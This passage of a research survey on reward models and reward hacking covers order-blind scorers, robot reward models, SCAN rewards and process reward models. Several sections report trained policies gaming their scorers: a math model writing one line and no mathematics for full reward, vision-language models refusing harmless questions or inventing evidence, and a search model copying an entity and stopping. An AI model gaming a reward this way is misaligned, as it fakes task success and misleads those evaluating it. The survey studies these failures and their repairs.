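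Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, in which they treat the added reward as an estimate h(s) of what the agent can still earn from state s and compare it with the true value V*(s) under the best policy. If the only reward is 1 at the goal and each step of delay multiplies it by γ, a state k steps from the goal has the value γᵏ. An undeserved reward makes the goal seem closer than it is. With γ = 0.95, a state 40 steps away has a true value of 0.13, but if it seems only 20 steps away, the estimate is 0.36.

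An upper bound on the resulting loss has two parts. The first adds up V* − h along the best path, so it grows when the estimates h are too low. Estimates that are far too low give the agent no help. The second adds up how far h exceeds the best value available in training, over the states the agent actually visits. If the estimates are cautious enough, this second part cannot be positive. If some are too high, the agent seeks out those states, which can lead it away from the goal and keep the sum growing.

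The proof covers only some kinds of missed reward, because it requires more than that h never overestimates. When a step earns nothing, h(s) must also be no larger than γ times the estimate for the best next state. A single missed reward can violate this condition. If h is correct in one state and zero in all the states that follow, the first estimate breaks the condition even though no estimate exceeds the true value. The theorem therefore supports a scorer that is consistently cautious, but not one that misses successes at random. In the noisy-verifier model, by contrast, undeserved and missed rewards count equally.

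### Paying once for each instruction

Huang and colleagues' repair, BiMI, replaces the running similarity reward with

max(1[similarity ≥ q] − p(l), 0).

The bracket equals 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise, and q is set so that about 90% of known matches pass. The term p(l) is the fraction of steps in the previous round of training at which sentence l passed the threshold. If "climb the ladder" passed at 30% of steps, its reward is now 0.7. Each sentence is rewarded only once.

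In Minigrid, BiMI raised the score from 12.4 to 37.5 with Pixl2R and from 19.4 to 33.6 with ELLM-. Both beat plain PPO but not the exploration bonus alone, which scored 55.5. Combining BiMI with the bonus gave 57.7 and 56.2, hardly more than the bonus alone. The combination helped more in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0.27 to 0.28, compared with 0.17 for the bonus alone. In Crafter, BiMI lowered the scores to 8.0 and 9.4, although the threshold without the discount p(l) had raised them slightly, to 10.7 and 11.1. The discount probably hurt because the agent must drink water repeatedly to survive, and BiMI gives less reward for anything that happens often.

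BiMI changes how training uses the score but not the representation. If events in the wrong order still score above the threshold, the agent gets the reward, though only once, and the program moves on to the next sentence. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) instead trains the representation so that similarity follows the course of an action. In a test of the scorer alone, on three video clips with two consecutive actions each, the new reward rose and fell with the action named in the instruction.

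### Learning from the agent's own failures

A reward model for instructions about structure had already worked well in a simpler setting. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a small grid of coloured blocks and gave it instructions like "put a red circle above a blue square". Swapping the two blocks would violate the instruction, so the reward model needed more than a bag of words to judge success.

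The AGILE method trains the reward model and the agent together. The reward model learns from a collection of correctly finished grids and uses the agent's recent grids as examples of failure. If the agent finds a wrong arrangement that earns reward, that arrangement soon enters the training data as a failure. But as the agent improves, many of its grids are correct and still labeled as failures. AGILE therefore discards the 75% of the agent's grids that the reward model scores highest and trains the reward model on the rest.

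The reward model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%, and the agent also succeeded 99.5% of the time. An agent with the true reward and an additional prediction task reached 99.9%. Success was just as high on instructions that Bahdanau and colleagues had held out of training. The network's design may partly explain these results, because it followed the grammar of each instruction and so made each block's role explicit. But a version that read the instruction as a plain sequence still reached 97.5%.

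Early in training, 20% to 50% of AGILE's judgements were false positives, depending on the settings. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that these helped the agent by giving it easier goals at first. False positives may therefore do little harm if the scorer soon learns to reject them, whereas Huang and colleagues' scorers stayed fixed while the agents exploited them.

AGILE bases its reward only on the state of the grid, so it cannot reward events for happening in a particular order. It also needed more than 100,000 examples for its best results. On a harder task, building shapes from blocks, the agent succeeded in 92% of trials with four blocks but 24% with eight. It usually tried to build the right shape but couldn't move the other blocks out of the way, so an accurate reward did not guarantee a capable policy.

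### Robot reward models

Newer robot reward models build on large vision-language models, but they also need examples of failure, which most robot datasets lack. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates them by pairing videos of robots succeeding with instructions the robots had not followed, or by cutting the videos short. Its models rate an attempt from 1 to 5. The smaller model's average error was 0.85 points when trained with both kinds of artificial failure, 1.08 without the shortened videos and 1.45 with neither. But most of the test data contained the same kinds of artificial failure. On the part with natural successes and failures, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases.

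Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. Success rose from 5% to 50% on the first task and from 10% to 80% on the second. It reached 75% and 90% when a person gave the rewards, and 10% and 45% when Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a less accurate scorer, gave them. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the success rates do not show what the robot did when it failed.

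*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives an extreme example of a reward model failing to recognize whether a task is complete. A vision-language model supplied the rewards for training an agent on an assembly task, and it gave many of them before the task was complete. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task.

In *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a scorer called RoboReward often gave full marks to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. Liang and colleagues trained their own scorer, Robometer, to report no progress when a video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, and falling progress when part of a video runs backwards. Training with Robometer raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, where the scorer also determines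 when the first stage is complete, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement.

### The right action on the wrong object

Robometer still has trouble when a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and counted how often it opened the upper one instead. The counts came from the simulator, so they don't depend on the scorer. The last column of the table gives wrong-drawer failures as a share of the two outcomes combined.

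| Reward | Success (%) | Wrong drawer (%) | Share wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 45 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 48 |
| RoboReward | 23.1 | 25.7 | 53 |
| True task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 34 |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 31.3 | 16.0 | 34 |

Training on Robometer made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Most other attempts achieved little and scored low. These other failures fell from about 69% of attempts to 48%, but the ratio of successes to wrong-drawer failures hardly changed, much as in the best-of-n example with captions. Training on the true completion reward, which distinguishes the two, reduced the share of wrong-drawer failures to a third.

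A developer could easily miss this, because the success rate rises and the scorer looks accurate. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer. When the instruction named the upper drawer instead, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Liang and colleagues had trained Robometer to use the instruction by pairing videos with instructions for other tasks, but it could probably reject many of those pairs without checking which of several similar objects the robot had moved.

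In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. The untrained policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. Training with Robometer therefore raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the wrong cube was in that position. When Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, training reduced the rate from 18% to zero because the red cube was now in the position that Robometer scored higher.

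Luo and colleagues had predicted both results before training. They took attempts by the untrained policy and compared the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace, which were all attempts for the drawers and the correct stacks for the cubes. If the failures score higher, training should make them more common. This check applies the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. It was right in all nine of their studies, seven of which they predicted in advance. It requires 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while one training run uses 5,040 attempts.

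The repair in the table's last row also follows from this analysis. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images. An upper drawer the robot opened now appears untouched, so the average score of wrong-drawer failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19. With the cubes, the repair eliminated wrong stacks. Subtracting the score for an instruction that names the wrong drawer is simpler, but it failed because it ranked wrong-drawer attempts above successes.

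The effect carried over to a physical robot. The untrained policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. Policies trained in simulation with Robometer did so in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained with the completion reward and 10.8% for those trained with the re-rendered reward. Re-rendering needs a simulator during training, but the trained policy can work without one.

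### Order in newer systems

These robot experiments trained policies to act on the right object and finish the task, but none used negated instructions or two actions whose order affected the score. Recent work on order mostly tests policies and scorers separately. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes robot policies that had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction reversed the order, they often still placed the apple first, and when it mentioned only the apple, they frequently added the banana. The paper doesn't trace these errors to a reward model. Training with a scorer that ignored order would not directly correct the ordering error, because both sequences would earn the same reward.

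Scorers built on vision-language models may well be poor at judging the order of events. *RoboReason* (Anupam, Lal and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models struggled to put shuffled pictures of a robot's work back in order, though training on such puzzles helped considerably. Rewarding correct answers about videos is a less certain remedy. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports that after such training, a model with 4 billion parameters began to benefit from seeing frames in their original order, but one with 8 billion improved even when it received no frames.

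## Language models trained with order-blind and reasoning scorers

Order errors are easy to detect when the output is a string of symbols. In SCAN, a dataset of artificial commands, a model must translate "jump twice and turn left" into the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained language models on SCAN and three similar datasets. One of their rewards ignores order, so the experiment is close to a controlled test of how an order-blind scorer affects a policy.

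### Rewarding the right elements in any order

The order-blind reward compares the set of distinct elements in the output, P_out, with the set in the correct answer, P_gold:

R_elements = |P_out ∩ P_gold| / |P_gold|.

For the command above, P_gold contains JUMP and LTURN. The correct answer scores 1, but so do LTURN JUMP and any longer string that contains both actions, such as one with an unnecessary RUN.

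A second reward scores only the pattern. It replaces each distinct action with a placeholder, so the correct answer becomes x₁ x₁ x₂, and measures the fraction of positions where the output's pattern matches. WALK WALK RTURN therefore gets the full reward. Fu and Liu also used an exact-match reward, which is 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 otherwise.

They first trained each model on correct answers, then continued with GRPO and a KL penalty. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on two difficult tests. SCAN's length test requires longer sequences than those in the training examples. The CFQ test requires database queries that combine familiar parts in new ways. All figures are percentages, and "pattern" is the average agreement by position.

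| Training | CFQ, exact | CFQ, pattern | SCAN, exact | SCAN, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 77.4 | – | 11.9 | – |
| Exact-match reward | 81.5 | – | 18.5 | – |
| Elements only | 81.6 | 88.4 | 21.0 | 89.7 |
| Pattern only | 82.7 | 90.2 | 22.1 | 92.2 |
| Elements and pattern | 83.4 | 90.5 | 23.4 | 92.4 |

Neither partial reward seems to have damaged the part of the output it didn't score. The order-blind reward raised exact accuracy on both tests and did at least as well as the exact-match reward. After training with the pattern reward, outputs still contained 97% to 98% of the elements.

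One possible reason is that outputs with missing elements are usually wrong in other ways too. A model trained on short sequences may stop too early, which breaks the pattern and leaves out the last actions. Training on the element reward would then make complete sequences more common. But if training only removed incomplete outputs and left the proportions among the rest unchanged, more than 40% of the original outputs would have to lack an element to explain the rise from 11.9% to 21.0%. Fu and Liu do not report how many did.

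Training may also have concentrated the policy on answers it already gave fairly often. In Fu and Liu's tests on SCAN commands, the model trained only on correct answers succeeded on 11.0% of commands with one attempt and 23.8% with ten. The figures were 18.6% and 23.8% for the model trained with the exact-match reward, and 23.9% and 24.4% for the one trained with the combined reward. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the policy few new answers but made the right ones much more likely. Fu and Liu did not run this test for the element reward alone. Ties can have the same effect when the more common output is correct, as it may often have been here.

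Most of the structural errors remained. After training on the element reward, SCAN outputs contained 97.8% of the required actions on average. SCAN has only six different actions, so an output missing a required action loses at least a sixth of its score. This means at most about 13% of outputs can have been missing one. Since only 21% were correct, at least 66% contained every required action and were still wrong.

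The reward may also not have been truly order-blind. The paper's text describes training on one partial reward at a time, but its diagram shows the exact-match reward alongside the partial ones. The weights of 0.1 for elements and 0.2 for pattern would make sense if the partial rewards were small additions to a main reward of 1. If every run included exact match, order still affected the reward. Another run, with a reward unrelated to the answer, would show how much of the gain came from the extra training itself.

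A policy can also exploit a reward for including the right elements. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sun and Kazakov in which a model answered questions by searching a database of facts. The reward included a bonus if entities from the search results appeared in the answer. This rewarded a shortcut in which the model ran one search, copied an entity and stopped. Fu and Liu's element reward has a similar loophole, because a string of all six actions would always score 1. Their policy did not exploit it, perhaps because the initial training had made such strings extremely rare.

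### Reward models that read the question and the answer together

Developers training a chat assistant seldom have a correct answer to compare its responses with, so they use learned reward models. Most of these are language models that process the question and answer as one text and output a score. Every word of the answer can interact with every word of the question, so the argument that a single vector per input loses the arrangement of the words doesn't apply to them. They can still learn to rely on other features, however.

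One symptom is that a reward model gives different scores to texts with the same meaning. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and applied 28 kinds of change that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing the texts, introducing typing errors, putting spaces around punctuation and renaming the variables in a program. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing.

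Such a weakness can stay hidden in RewardBench's mathematics questions, where every correct solution gives its final answer in a box and every wrong one gives it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had evidently used the format as a clue, so a policy trained against such a scorer could gain reward by putting its final answers in boxes.

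RM-Bench makes such clues less useful because its right and wrong answers come from the same language model, GPT-4o, so a scorer cannot succeed by recognizing a stronger writer's style. Liu and colleagues obtained the wrong answers by prompting GPT-4o to include subtle errors or by sampling repeatedly until it made one. According to *RightDiff*, the reward model ArmoRM picks the better answer 90.4% of the time on RewardBench but 67.7% on RM-Bench. GPT-4o, used as a judge, drops from 86.7% to 72.5%. RM-Bench tests both sensitivity to small errors and resistance to style, so these drops reflect weaknesses in both.

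### Scores that stay the same when the meaning changes

For reasoning, developers often use process reward models, which score a solution step by step. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much these scores depend on the question. They kept the solution the same and removed the question, replaced it with another or changed its numbers. Removing the question changed the scores least, and changing the numbers usually changed them most.

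Xu and colleagues also used a process reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions from a mathematics model. Averaged over four test sets, accuracy was 64.4% for a single solution, 66.5% for the chosen solution, and 66.1% for the chosen solution when the question was removed from the reward model's input. They conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it follows from the problem.

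A milder interpretation of their results is that the question adds little information, because a solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions it needs. The scorer also reacts strongly to changed numbers, which shows that it compares the question and the solution when both are present. It is more sensitive to numbers than COMET, the translation metric that barely lowered its score for a wrong year. The danger is a solution that misreads the question and then reasons correctly. If a problem says that Anna gave Ben three apples and the solution says that Ben gave them to Anna, every later step can be consistent, and only comparing the solution with the question reveals the swapped roles.

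Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, tested scorers on particular types of reasoning error. They had GPT-4o insert errors into correct mathematical solutions, producing 6,216 problems with every step labeled. Human checkers found the changes correct in over 92% of a sample. The table shows four of the nine categories, with scores out of 100, adjusted for a scorer's tendency to accept or reject steps.

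| Scorer | Missing premise | Subtly altered statement | Contradictory steps | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 60.9 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.6 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 60.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 63.3 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 62.7 |
| People | 81.6 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 81.7 |

The scorers did worst on missing premises and circular reasoning. Detecting either requires looking at how steps relate to one another, since each step may look correct in isolation. Increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters added only about three points on each. These scorers are almost two years old, and newer ones may do better. Neither PRMBench nor RM-Bench has a separate category for lost negations or swapped roles, so a reward model could do well on both benchmarks and still miss these errors.

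### Process reward models under training

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) analyzed the sensitivity of process reward models and ran an experiment on a policy. For the sensitivity analysis, they made four kinds of edit that preserve a solution's meaning and four that disrupt its reasoning or its link to the question. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

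| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder a sentence, same meaning | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

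Both scorers were stable under rewording, unlike many of the chat reward models in reWordBench, and both reacted strongly to changed numbers. They differed most clearly on inserted assumptions, where Qwen's average drop was five times as large as the other scorer's. Some of these assumptions may be harmless, though. In the paper's example, the solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before, which doesn't necessarily make the calculation wrong.

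The results for substituted questions are inconsistent. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalizes a mismatched question, typically by about 0.8, while Qwen mostly fails to. But the average drop is larger for Qwen, so it is unclear which scorer depends more on the question.

The reordering test cannot show that either scorer represents order. It turns "Josh has 2 apples and got two more, so he has 4" into "Josh has 4 apples, since he had 2 and got two more". The score should stay the same, and it does, but a scorer that ignored order would also pass. Testing whether a scorer represents order would require a reordering that breaks the argument, such as one that uses a result before the step that derives it.

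Tiwari and colleagues then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A process reward model supplied the only reward. With a smaller Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero.

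Reward rose without a matching gain in correctness, but correctness had little room to fall because the policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start. AIME has 30 problems a year, so solving one gives an accuracy of 3.3%. Even a perfect scorer would have had little to reinforce, because hardly any of the policy's samples were correct. The experiment shows that a policy can earn a high score without learning to solve problems. It does not show whether the same scorers would harm a policy that often solved them.

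The two policies failed in different ways. The policy trained with Skywork wrote elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. To find out how much of the gain in score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording.

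This seems inconsistent with the sensitivity analysis, where rephrasing lowered Skywork's score by just 0.02. Part of the discrepancy may come from the scorer's size, since the analysis used a 7-billion-parameter version and the training used a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training also moves the policy towards whatever wording raises the score, so it can produce outputs whose scores are unusually sensitive to wording. A sensitivity analysis on ordinary solutions can therefore miss a weakness that the trained policy exploits.

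With Qwen as the scorer, the policy learned to write one introductory line and no mathematics. Qwen rates a solution by its worst step, and a solution that makes no claims has no wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues' method, PURE, also uses the lowest step score, because adding up the scores had encouraged policies to pile up highly rated intermediate steps. Taking the minimum removes that incentive but still rewards saying as little as possible. The captioners similarly made fewer spatial errors by mentioning fewer relations.

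### Rewarding visual evidence

Developers sometimes try to fix a weak reward by adding a check for the missing information. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with vision-language models that had to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. They compared three rewards. The simplest scored only the form of the response and strongly encouraged refusals. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added keywords for visual evidence and penalties for invented details.

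A much larger vision-language model then judged the trained policies' responses. The table shows the percentage it classified as reward hacking, meaning the response earned reward through a shortcut such as refusing a harmless question or inventing evidence.

| Reward | 2B model | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Form and answer keywords | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
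| Form, answer and evidence keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

At every size, the answer keywords helped and the evidence keywords hurt slightly. Yao and colleagues explain that a policy can satisfy the evidence check by mentioning objects without using the picture. A keyword check is effectively a bag of words, so it would accept "the cat chases the dog" as evidence for a picture in which the dog chases the cat. On ambiguous questions, the gap for the smallest model widened from 2 points to 6.

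On a second task, answering questions about charts, a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, and adding the evidence reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether such a reward helps depends on how reliable the checker is. They say that they varied only the checker, but the task changed as well, so the comparison cannot isolate the checker's effect. They also used the same vision-language model as a judge, so a policy that had learned to satisfy it during training might look better than it was.

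The explanation is still plausible, and the rise under keyword checking is more convincing because it recurs at four model sizes. But the figures compare policies trained on different rewards, not one policy before and after training. Reinforcement learning improved the smallest model's responses by an average of 0.21 points on a ten-point scale when the reward included the answer keywords, and worsened them by 0.98 points when the reward covered form only.

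A related failure occurs when a model writes code to reproduce a chart. *Visual-ERM* (2026) shows that rewards based on text similarity can give nearly perfect scores to code that draws the wrong figure, and low scores to code that draws the right figure but is written differently. During training on such a reward, the policy's score rose quickly and levelled off, but its charts did not improve. A reward model trained to compare the drawn chart with the original produced the largest gains among the rewards tested. An image-similarity score without this specialized training failed in much the same way as the text score.

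### Training scorers on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording by training them on paraphrases. For each answer y to a question x, with a human score s, a language model wrote a paraphrase y′. The reward model then minimized

[r(x, y) − s]² + α [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²,

where r is its score and α = 10. At that weight, a gap of 0.1 between an answer and its paraphrase costs as much as an error of about 0.32 in the score. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on RewardBench before and after all the changes in reWordBench, most of which are not paraphrases.

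| Questions | Ordinary scorer, original | Ordinary scorer, changed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The new scorer lost less accuracy when the text changed, even for kinds of change absent from its training. However, it was less accurate on the original pairs, and on safety questions it was less accurate on both the original and the changed pairs. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from clues, such as formatting, that the scorer no longer used, but some may reflect a real loss of sensitivity. For example, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by the dog" should score the same, and a scorer can achieve that by ignoring which animal did the chasing. It would then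 also give the same score to "the cat chased the dog". It can learn to tell them apart only from examples in which a small change matters.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect on outputs. They used each scorer to choose the best of 64 answers and, in a separate experiment, trained the policy on the chosen answers. A language model acting as judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained scorer in up to 59% of comparisons. That model also wrote the paraphrases, which could have biased the comparison slightly. It judged overall quality, so the comparison doesn't show whether the policy made more or fewer structural errors.

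### Training scorers on differences that matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that supplies both kinds of example. A language model first lists the qualities that should determine an answer's score, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing everything else as little as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. These are near-miss pairs, although the quality that differs need not be structural.

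A rewrite often changes other features too. Removing an error may also make an answer longer, and the reward model might learn to prefer length. Crome therefore also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so a reward model that still prefers the longer one must be using something other than how well it answers the question. The ties should also make the reward model rely more on the question, which could help with the weakness that Xu and colleagues found.

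Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percentage points, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. It also did better than other methods on reWordBench. When Srivastava and colleagues used it to select the best of N answers, its advantage persisted as N grew, even though a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare answer with an undeservedly high score. They did not train the policy's parameters in these tests.

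A developer could apply the method to structure by having the language model swap subject and object, move a negation or reverse the order of two events. The scorer might then learn to detect only those alterations, a risk that also applied to the errors Amrhein and Sennrich planted for COMET. Adding pairs drawn from the policy's own mistakes would help, as it did for the captioners and for the agent in the grid of coloured blocks.

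*RightDiff* trains a reward model to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. A difference is material if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or an explicit requirement, so a swapped role would count. The model then derives criteria from the material differences and applies them to both answers. During training, it earns reward only if it picks the right answer, and the amount depends on how many of the differences in a verified reference list it found. This gives the model less incentive to pick the right answer by its length and invent a reason afterwards.

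The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 74.4% for the next best system tested. The researchers also used it to train policies by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. These policies won more comparisons on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, and longer answers did not fully explain the gains.
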